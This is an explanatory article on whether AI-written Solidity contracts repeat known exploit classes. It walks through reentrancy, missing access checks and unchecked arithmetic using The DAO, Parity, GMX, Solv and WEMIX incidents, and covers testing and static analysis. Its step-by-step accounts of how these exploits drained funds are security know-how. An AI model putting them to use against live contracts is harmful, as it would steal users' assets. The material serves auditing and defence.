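# Does AI-written Solidity repeat the exploit classes of human-written contracts? Reentrancy, missing access checks and unchecked arithmetic as a test of AI code safety

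## Solidity contracts, their known weaknesses and what "inherit" would mean

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. It is stored on a blockchain, a public record that a large network of computers keeps without a central authority. People can add to the record but not delete from it, and usually nobody can change a contract once it is in place. Ethereum, launched in July 2015, is the most prominent blockchain for smart contracts, and Solidity is the main language for writing them.

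Language models now write Solidity. Over the past ten years, human programmers have publicly lost money to a fairly small set of recurring mistakes in the language, most of which have a name and a known fix. That makes Solidity a convenient place to test whether AI-written code repeats the errors of earlier human code. Saying that models "inherit" human vulnerabilities can mean three different things, and telling them apart takes some background on how contracts run and how they go wrong.

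### How a contract runs and how it fails

A contract consists of stored data and functions that act on that data. Each contract has an address and a balance in ether, Ethereum's currency. To use one, somebody sends the network a transaction naming the contract, the function and the inputs, and pays a fee that depends on how much computation the function needs, measured in "gas". The computers in the network run the function, agree on the result and add it to the record. If the code hits an error, every transfer and every change to the stored data in that transaction is normally reversed, but the sender still pays the fee.

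Atzei, Bartoletti and Cimoli, in *A Survey of Attacks on Ethereum Smart Contracts (SoK)* (2017), give the example of a wallet that belongs to one owner. Its payment function first stops with an error if the caller is anyone else. Then it checks that the wallet holds enough ether, updates a running total for the recipient, and sends the money. The first step is an access check, which limits who may call a function. Without it, the wallet would still work for its owner, but anyone else could also spend its ether, because anyone can send a transaction to a contract's public functions.

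Sending the money is an external call, which hands control from one contract to another address, whose code may then run. Nothing further happens if the recipient is a person's account, but if it is a contract, the transfer triggers its "fallback function", which the contract's author can program at will. A line written to pay an address may therefore let a stranger's code run in the middle of the programmer's own. How much that code can do depends on the form of the call. Solidity's "send" instruction, as Atzei and colleagues describe it, passes on only 2,300 units of gas, too little for the recipient to change any stored data, while other forms pass on more.

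Reentrancy arises from this. Suppose a vault holds 100 ether for many depositors, one of whom owns 10. The withdrawal function looks up the depositor's record, pays out 10 ether and then sets the record to zero. If the depositor is a contract, its code runs during the payment and can call the withdrawal function again. The record still reads 10, so the vault pays again. The main fix is to have the function check the record, update it and only then pay. *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks* (2026), a page by OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, describes several less obvious variants. The recipient may call back into a different function from the one that paid it, or into another contract that relies on the same out-of-date figures. The page's recent example is GMX, a trading platform that lost $42 million in July 2025 through a flaw introduced by an unaudited 2022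 patch.

Unchecked arithmetic is integer calculation that wraps around at the limit of its range instead of stopping with an error. OWASP's *SC08:2025* (2025) gives the example of an eight-bit number, which holds values from 0 to 255, so subtracting 1 from 0 gives 255. If the number is an account balance, someone who spends more than they have can end up with a much larger balance. Since version 0.8.0, the Solidity compiler has added a check to each arithmetic operation, so that an overflow reverts the transaction. Programmers can still turn the check off with the keyword "unchecked", often to save gas.

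Smart contracts hold money directly, so an exploit typically means an immediate financial loss, as the security consultancy NCC Group (2018) observed. Their code is also public. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan, 2026) points out that an attacker can simulate attacks on a deployed contract offline, run the same analysis tools as its developer, or ask a language model to find the flaw. The developer cannot simply patch a deployed contract. Some developers work around this with a proxy, a fixed address that forwards calls to replaceable code, but if the proxy is badly guarded, an attacker can replace the code. A theft can in principle be undone, but only by revising the blockchain itself, as Ethereum's community did after the 2016 attack on The DAO.

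### Ten years of lists

Atzei and colleagues gave what they called the first systematic account of these weaknesses. They sorted twelve causes by the level at which each arises: six in the Solidity language, three in the bytecode that Ethereum executes and three in the blockchain. Reentrancy is one of the six in Solidity, but missing access checks and integer overflow have no entry. This is probably partly because the Parity and BeautyChain thefts, which made those two mistakes notorious, came after the survey. The other reason may be that they attributed much of the trouble to a mismatch between Solidity and programmers' intuitions, since the language looks like JavaScript but behaves differently. That explanation fits reentrancy well but not missing access checks, which a programmer can forget in any language.

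A year later, all three classes topped the Decentralized Application Security Project (DASP) Top 10. NCC Group's project aimed to do for smart contracts what OWASP had done for web applications, and its list drew on what its makers had found most damaging or surprising. Certcube's *Decentralized Application Security Project*, a security company's blog post, lists reentrancy first, access control second and arithmetic issues third.

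*EIP-1470* (Wagner, 2018) proposed the SWC Registry to give auditors and toolmakers common names for weaknesses. Each weakness was to have a number, a definition, a remedy and sample contracts. The registry came to hold 37 entries, including integer overflow (SWC-101) and reentrancy (SWC-107). It has no single entry for access control. An unprotected withdrawal is SWC-105 and an unprotected self-destruct instruction is SWC-106, and both refer to "improper access control" in the general catalogue of software weaknesses. The order of the entries has no significance, according to *All smart contract security issues in one place* (Consensys Diligence, 2019), which comes from the group that created the registry.

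Researchers still widely use SWC numbers, although the registry has gained no entries since 2020. The SWC Registry's *Smart Contract Weakness Classification and Test Cases* (2018) now opens with a notice that active maintenance has ended and a referral to the EthTrust specification, which incorporated all of the registry's weaknesses in 2022. A study that checks AI-written code against the SWC list alone is therefore limited to weaknesses catalogued by 2020.

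OWASP still updates its Smart Contract Top 10. OWASP (2023) ranked reentrancy first, integer overflow second and access control fourth. Cyber Security News reported that the 2025 edition ranked access control first, reentrancy fifth and overflow eighth. The newest edition, OWASP (2026), keeps access control first and puts reentrancy eighth and overflow ninth. It lists rounding and scaling mistakes separately, as "arithmetic errors", in seventh place.

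| List | Meaning of the order | Reentrancy | Access control | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzei and colleagues, 2017 | None | Listed | No entry | No entry |
| DASP Top 10, 2018 | Ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SWC Registry, 2018 to 2020 | None | SWC-107 | SWC-105, SWC-106 | SWC-101 |
| OWASP, 2023 | Ranking | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| OWASP, 2025 | Ranking | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| OWASP, 2026 | Forecast from 2025 data | 8 | 1 | 9 (overflow), 7 (rounding and scaling) |

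Reentrancy's fall from first place to eighth in three years doesn't show that programmers have more or less solved it. A rank is relative, and the 2025 edition added price oracle manipulation and flash loan attacks as separate categories. (A price oracle is a contract or service that supplies market prices to other contracts; a flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower takes out and repays within one transaction.) Reentrancy could have stayed just as common and still dropped below them. The categories also overlap. OWASP includes badly handled callbacks under "unchecked external calls", in sixth place, and adds that they often enable reentrancy, so one incident might reasonably go under either heading. The 2026 order is also a forecast, which OWASP derived from incidents and a survey of practitioners in 2025. According to a press release on CyberNewswire (2026), the security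 company CredShields led the analysis of exploit patterns.

The decline in overflow, by contrast, has an obvious mechanism in the compiler's check. According to OWASP's *SC09:2026* (2026), overflow remains a risk in code that bypasses the check through "unchecked" blocks, low-level assembly or custom libraries, and in contracts on other platforms with different defaults. The check also misses rounding errors, since a badly rounded number is still within range. Access control has no comparable mechanism, because a compiler cannot determine whom the developer meant to let in.

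"Business logic" flaws rank second in 2026. In these, a lending or reward scheme breaks its own economic rules even though the low-level checks look correct. This limits what the older classes can show about AI-written code, because a model could avoid reentrancy, missing access checks and unchecked arithmetic every time and still produce a contract that lets an attacker steal its funds.

### Measuring function and measuring safety

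A functional test checks whether code does what its specification asks under intended use. For the vault, a tester might deposit 10 ether, withdraw 4 and confirm that 6 remain on record. The vault passes this test whether it pays before or after updating its records. The order matters only when a recipient calls back into the vault before the withdrawal finishes.

An exploit test checks whether a known kind of misuse succeeds against the code. To test the vault for reentrancy, the tester makes the recipient a contract that does call back, and fails the vault if more ether leaves than the recipient had deposited. For an access check, the tester calls the owner's function from a stranger's address. For arithmetic, the tester supplies values at the edge of the range. Exploit tests can use the same tools as functional tests, and OWASP recommends unit tests aimed at reentrancy. An exploit test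 covers only the misuses its author thought to include.

Do and colleagues write that many developers generate a contract once and stop if it passes the basic functional tests. If they are right, those developers would miss flaws that only security tests catch.

An easier way to look for possible vulnerabilities is to use a static analyser, a tool that searches code for risky patterns without running it. Slither is the one that appears most often in work on AI-written Solidity. It grades each warning, called a finding, for severity and confidence. *SolEval* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI-written Solidity, defines the vulnerability rate as the share of generated functions with at least one finding that Slither grades as high risk with high confidence.

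A count of findings can overstate the number of vulnerabilities. Wagner's proposal for the registry defined a weakness as an error that could contribute to harm under the right conditions, and a vulnerability as something that leads a system into an undesirable state. A finding points at most to a weakness, and some findings are false alarms. For example, some forms of external call report failure by returning "false", and the calling code continues unless its author added a check for that value. About 28% of contracts in one analysis lacked the check, but Atzei and colleagues note that its absence does not necessarily make a contract vulnerable.

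On the functional side, the usual measure is Pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated solutions passes all functional tests. Peng and colleagues take their estimator from HumanEval, a 2021 set of 164 Python tasks. For each task the model generates n solutions, of which c pass. Then

$$\text{Pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

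The fraction is the probability that k solutions, drawn at random from the n without replacement, all come from the n − c failures. One minus the fraction is therefore the probability that at least one of the k succeeds, and the symbol in front means an average over all tasks.

Suppose a model writes 10 solutions to a task and 2 pass. Pass@1 for that task is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For Pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose 5 solutions from 10 and 56 ways to choose 5 from the 8 failures, so the result is 1 − 56/252, about 78%. If the model fails all 10 attempts at a second task, that task scores zero, and Pass@5 over the two tasks is about 39%. (Plugging the 20% success rate into the formula for independent tries, 1 − 0.8⁵, would give only 67% for the first task. On average that shortcut comes out too low, which is why researchers prefer the version with combinations.)

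Pass@k credits a model if at least one of k attempts succeeds. This makes sense when tests can identify a good solution and the user can discard the rest. It is much less reassuring for security, because purely functional tests may well select a contract that works but is unsafe, and the score won't reflect the flaw. Once the user deploys that contract, an attacker can try to exploit it as many times as they like.

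### Three claims in one word

The statement that AI-written Solidity inherits human vulnerabilities could mean any of three things. The occurrence claim is that the known exploit classes occur in AI-written code. The stronger comparison claim is that they occur there at least as often as in human-written code for the same task. The origin claim is that they occur because models learned them from human code. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

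The occurrence claim is the easiest to establish, because one generated contract with a confirmed reentrancy flaw shows that reentrancy occurs. Estimating how often it occurs requires a sample, with the prompts and model versions stated, and some check on whether the findings are exploitable. In a study of frequency, Do and colleagues generated contracts for several kinds of application with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and concluded that severe flaws were frequent enough to rule out deployment without further review. Newer models have since replaced these 2025 models, so the result dates quickly as an estimate of frequency. The study also doesn't show whether a human programmer given the same instructions would have done better.

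That falls under the comparison claim, which needs a human baseline, meaning human-written code for the same task, measured with the same tools. A fair baseline is hard to find. Human contracts from 2018 predate the compiler's overflow check, so a model writing for a current compiler would do better on arithmetic regardless of skill. Well-known open-source libraries would bias the comparison against the model, because experts have reviewed them for years and they are hardly typical of human work. Code that doesn't work can also distort the results. A withdrawal function that never pays anyone cannot suffer from reentrancy, so an incompetent model may look safe. A fair comparison would hold the compiler version and the specification fixed, and would report vulnerability only among working solutions. It would also need enough cases that a real difference would probably be detected.

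The origin claim is about causes, so the frequency of flaws alone will not settle it. The cleanest evidence would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with the flawed contracts in its data and one without, and comparing what they write. Short of that, a researcher could look in a model's output for close copies of particular flawed contracts, or for outdated habits that only older code would explain. Do and colleagues observe that generated contracts often reflect patterns common in open-source repositories and tutorials. This is suggestive, but it concerns a style that contracts without the flaws also share.

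A test of inheritance also has to exclude other explanations. If a prompt doesn't specify who may call a function, any writer, human or machine, may leave out the access check. And if Atzei and colleagues were right that Solidity misleads people who think in JavaScript, a model trained on a lot of JavaScript might go wrong for the same reason, by applying habits learned from good JavaScript code rather than from flawed contracts.

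Human-written code also includes fixes for known weaknesses. The SWC Registry has been public since 2018, and its entry on reentrancy shows a vulnerable sample contract alongside a corrected one. A model's public training data may well include both, together with years of audit advice. The origin claim could therefore be true and the comparison claim false, because a model might have learned both reentrancy and its fix from human programmers and make the error less often than they do.

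## Reentrancy in The DAO, 2016

The DAO was an investment fund made up of contracts on Ethereum, with no managers or board. Investors paid ether for tokens and were supposed to vote on which projects to back. The fund opened in April 2016 and raised more than $150 million in May, according to Fortune (2016). Members could leave by "splitting" from the fund, and its code then moved their share of the ether into a new fund of the same design, called a child DAO.

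On 17 June someone used the split function to take far more than their share. While the theft was still under way, Ethereum's creator explained in a blog post, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016), that the attacker had called the function again from inside the first call, collecting ether many times in a single transaction. An open letter claiming to be from the attacker put the total at 3,641,694 ether, about a third of the fund. Fortune valued the stolen ether at more than $60 million. The letter called the extra payments a feature of the code and described the ether as "rightfully claimed".

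### The fork

The stolen ether sat in a child DAO, whose rules stopped the attacker from withdrawing it for about 27 days. Buterin's post proposed a change to the network's software that would freeze the ether there. The community went further and adopted a hard fork, a change of rules that splits the blockchain in two unless everyone accepts it. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that neither the foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. In a poll weighted by holdings, 87% of the vote favoured the fork, but the voters held only about 5.5% of all ether.

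The fork took effect on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, from which The DAO's investors could reclaim their money, and that roughly 85% of miners (the operators who added new blocks to the blockchain at the time) followed it. The sum was larger than the theft because it included ether that volunteers had moved out of The DAO to protect it. Some users rejected the fork and kept the original blockchain running as Ethereum Classic, while the foundation committed itself to the forked one in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016). Developers of ordinary contracts can hardly count on a remedy that needs most of a network to agree.

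### A flaw that people already knew about

Reentrancy was already known before the attack on The DAO in June 2016. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), a post on the research blog Hacking Distributed, which had called for a moratorium on The DAO, noted that an earlier audit of Ethereum's virtual machine had identified the problem. Peter Vessenes had also blogged about it a week before the attack. CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016), published three days before the theft, described the weakness in The DAO's code for paying dividends and presented it as a general problem with how some developers wrote Solidity.

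Slock.it, the company behind the fund's code, had responded on 12 June. According to CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions*, the company said that it had patched its framework and that no DAO funds were at risk, and it urged The DAO to adopt the new version. Five days later, the attacker exploited the split function.

The DAO's programmers knew about reentrancy and about one instance of it in their own program, but still left another in place. A language model could likewise explain reentrancy and still write code that is vulnerable to it, so its ability to explain the flaw is weak evidence about whether its code is safe.

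### Following the ledger

*Security Considerations*, in Solidity's official documentation, explains reentrancy with a small fund whose withdrawal function sets the caller's share to zero only after the payment succeeds. The DAO's code also paid before debiting, according to CIO.

The vault in the earlier example holds 100 ether, of which one depositor owns 10. This depositor is a contract whose code calls the withdrawal function again whenever it receives a payment, up to twice.

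| Step | Vault holds | Depositor's record | Depositor has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| First withdrawal pays out | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Second withdrawal, called during the first payment, pays out | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Third withdrawal, called during the second payment, pays out | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| All three withdrawals finish, each setting the record to 0 | 70 | 0 | 30 |

The other depositors' records still add up to 90, but the vault holds only 70, so the last of them to withdraw will find the money gone. The attacker's record is zero, as it would be after an honest withdrawal, so only comparing the vault's holdings with its total debts would reveal the loss.

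A deposit-and-withdraw test from an ordinary account passes on this vault. It runs every line of the faulty function, so a developer measuring line coverage would see 100% for that function. Testing other sums or other ordinary depositors wouldn't expose the flaw, because an ordinary account has no code that could call back. Solidity's documentation says that it is usually easy to build software that works as expected, but much harder to check that nobody can use it in an unanticipated way.

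The faulty order is also reasonable. A careful programmer may not want to debit a customer until the payment has gone through, and according to the documentation, early contracts often delayed their updates for this reason. A model could produce the faulty order for the same reason, without having seen a vulnerable contract.

### Two defences and their gaps

The documentation recommends a pattern called checks-effects-interactions, in which the contract updates its records before paying. If the recipient calls back, the record is already zero, so the second payment is zero too. Failed payments are not a problem either, because they stop the function with an error, which restores the record.

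The other standard defence is a reentrancy lock. The contract stores a marker, which a protected function sets when it starts and clears when it ends. Any call to a protected function while the marker is set stops with an error. Programmers rarely write the lock themselves, since OpenZeppelin, a library of standard Solidity code, provides one that they can add to a function with one word. OWASP recommends using the lock and the pattern together.

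A lock protects only the functions that carry it. Suppose the vault has a second function that lets depositors assign their balance to someone else. If only the withdrawal function has a lock, the recipient of a payment can call the second function while being paid and assign its 10 ether, which is still on record, to an accomplice who withdraws it later. Updating the record before paying prevents this, as does putting the lock on both functions.

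Reentrancy is harder to prevent when one contract depends on another's data. Solidity's documentation warns that a called contract could change the data of another contract on which the caller depends. Updating the caller's own records before the call doesn't help if the outdated figure is in another contract, and a lock in one contract doesn't by itself stop calls to another. The programmer also may not realise that unknown code will run, because a call to a trusted contract can lead to a call to an unknown one.

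In read-only reentrancy, the callback causes a second contract to read a temporarily wrong value from the first, but takes nothing from the first itself. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 100 tokens worth one ether each, divided into 100 shares, so that a share is worth 2 ether. A member redeems 50 shares. The pool cancels them, sends 50 ether and then sends 50 tokens. When the ether arrives, the recipient's code runs while the pool still holds 50 ether and 100 tokens against 50 remaining shares, so a share appears to be worth 3 ether. A lending contract that read the price at that moment would lend too much against the shares. This happens even though the pool updates its share count before paying. A lock on the withdrawal function would not help, because the lending contract only reads the price. The function that reports the price would also have to check the lock and revert if it is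 set.

### Losses between contracts

The trading platform GMX lost about $42 million on 9 July 2025, even though the function the attacker used to get in had a lock. *#4 GMX Incident* (2026), a post-mortem by the security company BlockSec, explains that the lock covered only the contract that handled orders. The money was in a separate vault contract, which accepted instructions only while GMX was carrying out an order. One kind of order ended with a payment in ether, which ran the recipient's code while the vault was still accepting instructions. The recipient could then call the vault directly, bypassing the contracts that normally updated the average price at which traders had bet against an asset, one of GMX's key figures.

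GMX used that average to price shares in its pool. BlockBeats' *GMX Releases $40 Million Vulnerability Exploitation Event Recap*, which relays the company's report, says the attacker pushed the average for bitcoin from about $109,500 to about $1,900, and the price of a pool share rose from $1.45 to above $27. The attacker profited by redeeming shares at the false price, not by withdrawing the same balance twice, as The DAO's attacker had done.

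OWASP attributes the exploit to a lack of reentrancy locks. BlockSec's explanation is more convincing because it names the lock and explains why it failed. If BlockSec is right, a reviewer who only checked whether the payment function had a lock would have found one and missed the flaw. GMX had introduced the flaw in its 2022 patch for a different bug. CertiK's *GMX Incident Analysis* reports that GMX had paid a million-dollar bounty to the researchers who found that earlier bug, and that the 2025 attacker later returned about $37 million. The attacker kept $5 million as a bounty, according to the security company Halborn.

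A near miss from the same year had a similar cause. ChainSecurity's *f(x) Protocol* (2025) describes a flaw the firm found in April 2025 that put more than $2 million at risk in a single attack. The developers had assumed that outsiders could reach certain functions only through a controlled sequence of internal steps. An attacker could have taken out one flash loan inside another to re-enter the protocol and gain control of another user's position. ChainSecurity classifies the flaw as an access control problem, and GMX's vault could be classified the same way because it accepted instructions at the wrong moment. When several contracts are involved, the line between reentrancy and a missing access check is rather arbitrary, so counts of either class depend partly on who classifies the flaws.

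Solv Protocol, a platform for earning returns on bitcoin, suffered a smaller and more unusual loss in 2026. The Block's *Solv Protocol says exploit drained $2.7 million from Bitcoin yield vault* (2026) reported on 5 March that Solv would cover the losses. The vault issued new tokens in exchange for deposits of a particular kind of asset. Behnke (2026) points out in *Explained* that the standard for that asset requires a transfer to notify the recipient by calling one of the recipient's functions. Here the recipient was the vault, and both its notification function and its deposit function issued tokens for the same deposit. Halborn calls this "self-reentrancy".

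According to an automated security monitor quoted by The Block, the attacker used the flaw 22 times to turn 135 tokens into 567 million. Doubling 135 twenty-two times gives about 566 million, so the figures fit a vault that paid out double on every deposit. If so, an ordinary functional test that deposited this type of asset and counted the tokens returned could have caught the error. Tests of intended use can therefore reveal some reentrancy flaws, but they could not reveal The DAO's, because the harm required a recipient that misbehaved.

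These cases are too few to establish a trend, but they fit OWASP's current description of reentrancy. Its list of places to look includes the notifications that token standards require, flash loans that run the borrower's code before repayment, and systems that spread one operation over several contracts. All three hand control to other code as part of normal operation, often without a line that looks like a payment.

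### Testing AI-written code for reentrancy

In the simplest reentrancy test, the recipient calls back into the withdrawal function. A generated contract that fails this test has a real flaw, because money has left the vault. Failure would also be a poor result for the model, since the Solidity documentation shows the faulty code alongside its correction.

For the same reason, a pass is less impressive. The model may have reproduced the textbook answer to the textbook case, which is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar system. It may also have passed by luck, for example by paying with "send", which leaves the recipient too little gas to call back. According to the documentation, a future fork could change that allowance.

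Overflow checks can also hide the flaw. OWASP's example of vulnerable code pays the depositor and then subtracts the amount from the recorded balance, whereas Solidity's example sets the balance to zero. If a depositor with a balance of 10 uses reentrancy to withdraw 10 twice from a contract like OWASP's, the second subtraction takes 10 from 0. Code built with a current compiler then stops with an error, which undoes the extra payment. The contract therefore passes the simple test even though its steps are still in the wrong order, and another function that reads the outdated balance could make the flaw exploitable again. A static analyser that checks the order of steps is a cruder tool than the test, but it could flag this contract and so might give the more useful warning here.

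The greater limitation is that a model writing one contract from one prompt cannot make GMX's mistake, which lay in the relation between contracts. Testers would have to supply the surrounding contracts and decide which of their figures must agree at every moment. Solidity's documentation suggests a partial substitute, a self-check that compares what a contract holds with what it owes. In the example above, this check would show 70 ether held against 90 owed, whichever function the attacker had used. It would not protect the lender that read the pool's price at the wrong time, because the pool's own accounts balance by the end of the transaction.

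## Missing access checks in the Parity wallet, 2017

Parity Technologies made software for using Ethereum, including a "multi-signature" wallet, a jointly owned contract that releases money only if enough of its owners approve. The wallet failed twice in 2017, in July and in November, because outsiders could call the function that sets its owners. In the July thefts, the attacker needed two function calls and about 60 cents in fees to take over and empty a wallet.

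### The July theft

Parity had split the wallet into two contracts to save on fees. Each customer had a small contract that held the money and the list of owners. Nearly all the code was in a shared library contract that Parity deployed only once. When somebody called a customer's wallet, it ran the library's code on the wallet's own data. Hacking Distributed's *An In-Depth Look at the Parity Multisig Bug* (2017) compares the effect to pasting the library's code into the wallet.

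Each new wallet ran a library function called initWallet to record its owners. But wallets also forwarded any call that didn't match one of their own functions to the library, and initWallet didn't check who was calling or whether the wallet already had owners. Anyone could therefore call initWallet through an existing wallet, become its owner, pass the withdrawal function's ownership check and take the money.

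On 19 July an attacker took 153,037 ether, worth more than $30 million, from the wallets of three projects that had raised money by selling tokens. Parity counted 596 vulnerable wallets in its post-mortem, which the web page *Default Visibilities* reproduces. Volunteers used the same flaw to empty the other vulnerable wallets before a thief could, and secured more than 377,000 ether and $78 million in tokens for the owners. A fork like the one that rescued The DAO's investors was hardly possible, because no waiting period kept the attacker from moving the stolen ether.

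The original wallet didn't have this flaw. Developers from the Ethereum Foundation, Parity and elsewhere had written and audited it. Parity introduced the flaw when it split the wallet, as part of a 4,000-line change that was almost all user-interface code. Staff labelled the whole change as interface work, so it got one review, while sensitive contract code generally got at least two from experts. A Solidity expert who later audited the code also missed the flaw.

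### The November freeze

The day after the theft, Parity deployed a corrected library in which initWallet stopped with an error if the contract already had owners. OpenZeppelin's *Parity Wallet Hack Reloaded* explains that this check protected every customer's wallet but not the library itself, which was also a contract with its own address and data. Nobody had set up the library as a wallet, so its list of owners was empty and anyone who called initWallet on it directly would pass the check.

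In August a contributor called 3esmit pointed this out and advised Parity to call the function itself, "just to ensure no one will use it", according to IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug*. Parity interpreted the advice as a "convenience enhancement" and deferred the change to a regular update. On 6 November a user called devops199 called initWallet on the library, became its owner and ran its self-destruct function. This left the wallets that depended on the library without code to move their money.

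This froze 587 wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, worth about $170 million at the price given the following week in Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago*. Devops199 described the freeze as an accident, but the founder of a company with about $1 million in a frozen wallet called it deliberate. CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune* describes EIP-999, a 2018 proposal to change Ethereum's software to release the ether. The network did not adopt it.

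Parity explained that it had changed the audited contract as little as possible, so the shared library kept everything an ordinary wallet had, including a self-destruct function for retiring it. That function was reasonable in a wallet with one set of owners, but dangerous in code that hundreds of wallets depended on. A language model could make the same mistake by reproducing good code in a setting that the code wasn't written for.

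### A fault with no faulty line

In the reentrancy example, a reviewer who knows very little about the vault's purpose can still see the fault, because the payment comes before the update. When an access check is missing, however, every line in the code may be correct. Hacking Distributed made this point about initWallet, which did what its programmers intended and was dangerous only because outsiders could reach it.

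A deposit function that doesn't check its caller is probably fine, since anyone should be able to deposit money, but a function that changes a fee probably needs a check. Whether a missing check is a bug depends on what the developer intended, so a reviewer or tool needs to know who was meant to be allowed to call each function.

A static analyser can sometimes guess which functions need an access check. Hardly anyone wants strangers to withdraw a contract's funds or destroy it, so the analyser can reasonably flag any unguarded function that allows either. Guessing works less well for functions that update a price or a fee, because some systems deliberately let anyone trigger an update that follows a fixed formula. An analyser would raise many false alarms if it flagged all of these functions and miss real flaws if it ignored them.

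Changes to Solidity have helped only a little. In 2017 a function was open to everyone unless its programmer specified otherwise, and both Parity and Hacking Distributed called for the opposite default. Since version 0.5.0, the compiler has required programmers to state each function's visibility, but they can still choose "public".

It is also doubtful that a visibility keyword alone would have fixed the Parity wallet. Hacking Distributed argued that marking initWallet "internal", which limits a function to calls from within its own contract's code, would have prevented the attack. But OpenZeppelin noted that new wallets had to call initWallet from outside the library to set themselves up. If so, the keyword alone would also have prevented new wallets from doing this. OpenZeppelin's account is more convincing because initWallet needed to run only once per wallet, at creation, and no visibility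 keyword can express that rule.

### "The owner can change the fee"

Suppose a customer asks a model for a marketplace contract that takes 2% of each sale, and adds that "the owner can change the fee." A function that anyone can call would literally meet this specification, since the owner can call it too. But the customer almost certainly meant that only the owner can change the fee. Most programmers would interpret the request that way, and a capable model probably would too.

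A vaguer request, such as "make the fee adjustable", leaves the model to guess who should be allowed to change the fee. The customer might mean whoever deployed the contract, token holders by vote, or each seller for their own listings. If the model adds no check, anyone can change it.

Even "only the owner can change the fee" doesn't specify who the owner is or how high the fee can go. A common choice of owner is the address that deployed the contract, which works well if a person deploys it directly. If another contract creates the marketplace, that contract becomes the owner, and nobody can ever change the fee unless the owner contract has a function for doing so. Without an upper limit, an owner could raise the fee to 100% and keep all the proceeds from every sale.

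This makes missing access checks hard to count in AI-written code. If the prompt named the owner and the model still left the function open, the model made an error. If the prompt named nobody, the contract may be just as dangerous, but the person who wrote the prompt shares the blame. Both cases are evidence that the weakness occurs in AI-written code. A fair comparison with human programmers would need to tell both the programmers and the model in writing who may do what, because a programmer at a company can ask colleagues who is supposed to set the fee, and a model answering a single prompt usually can't.

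### Three defences that can fail

The simplest defence is an ownership modifier, a reusable check that a programmer attaches to a function by adding a word, typically "onlyOwner". Like a reentrancy lock, it protects only the functions that carry it. It also relies on an accurate record of the owner. Parity's withdrawal function checked ownership correctly in July, but the attacker had already used initWallet to change the owner on record. OWASP's *SC01:2026* adds that programmers can be wrong about who is calling. For example, if the marketplace's owner is a contract that forwards requests from anyone, the ownership check will let everyone through.

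Larger systems often use roles, so that one account can change fees and another can pause trading, but neither can do both. Some account still has to assign the roles. Antipov (2026) reports in *Смарт-контракт надо тестировать от имени врага* that OpenZeppelin's library gives this right by default to DEFAULT_ADMIN_ROLE, and that the library's documentation recommends guarding that role especially carefully. Whoever holds it can normally grant themselves every other role, so giving it to an everyday account undoes most of the separation. Antipov also cites Wasabi Protocol, which lost more than $5 million in May 2026 to an attacker with administrative access. Permission changes there took effect immediately, so nobody had time to step in.

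One-time initialisers are set-up functions that should work only once, as initWallet was supposed to. Programmers normally record a contract's owner in a constructor, which is code that runs when the network creates the contract. That doesn't work behind a proxy, because the constructor of the replaceable code writes to that code's own data, not the proxy's. Programmers therefore use an ordinary function that checks it hasn't run before. In November 2017 Parity's check worked for the wallets, but the first person to call initWallet on the library itself could become its owner.

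WEMIX, a South Korean blockchain platform, lost money on 26 July 2026 through a flaw in two contracts that supported WEMIX Dollar, a token meant to keep the value of one US dollar. *5 225 525 токенов из воздуха* (Antipov, 2026) relays the team's findings. Each contract had an initialiser, a set-up function that recorded the contract's owner and was supposed to run once. An upgrade in November 2022 raised the limit to two runs, presumably so that the team could repeat the set-up. The team never did, so for more than three and a half years anyone could run the function a second time.

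The attacker used that run to become the owner of both contracts and then created about 5.2 million WEMIX Dollars, but took much less: 723,244 units of the dollar-linked token that backed WEMIX Dollar and 34,752 of the platform's ordinary coins. The team found no sign of stolen keys or a break-in to its internal systems, which makes this a clearer example than the many "access control" losses that involve a stolen key. The two contracts were almost out of use by then, and WEMIX had been planning to retire them.

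### Testing as a stranger

Functional tests usually call a function from an account that is allowed to use it. For the marketplace, the tester calls as the owner, sets the fee to 3% and confirms that the contract takes 3% of the next sale. The contract passes whether or not it has an access check. According to Hacking Distributed, most developers' tests would have missed Parity's flaw for this reason. It recommended testing every function's visibility.

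The missing test, in which a stranger tries to change the fee, is short. The table below shows the results of this test and a similar one for the set-up function on three versions of the marketplace. In the first two versions, set-up can run only once.

| Test | Anyone can change the fee | Only the owner can | Only the owner can, but anyone can repeat set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner changes the fee | Pass | Pass | Pass |
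| Contract refuses a stranger who tries to change the fee | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Contract refuses a stranger who tries to repeat set-up | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The owner's test gives the same result for all three versions, but it is still necessary because a function that rejects every caller would pass the stranger's test.

Once somebody has specified the roles, a developer can write these tests almost mechanically. A contract with ten restricted functions and three kinds of caller needs thirty calls, each with a known correct result. Antipov describes a September 2026 guide that recommends this approach, as well as trying many random addresses and checking whether users can raise their own privileges or replace the code behind a proxy.

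The hard part is deciding who should be allowed to call each function. If a model writes both the contract and its tests from the same vague prompt, both will probably reflect the same guess about access. For example, if the contract lets anyone adjust the fee, the tests are unlikely to check that a stranger is refused. The customer therefore has to supply the list of roles, or at least check it.

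Tests also need to cover every contract in the system. After Parity's July repair, a customer's wallet would have rejected a stranger's call to initWallet, so a test on the wallet would have passed. Only the same call to the library's own address would have revealed the flaw.

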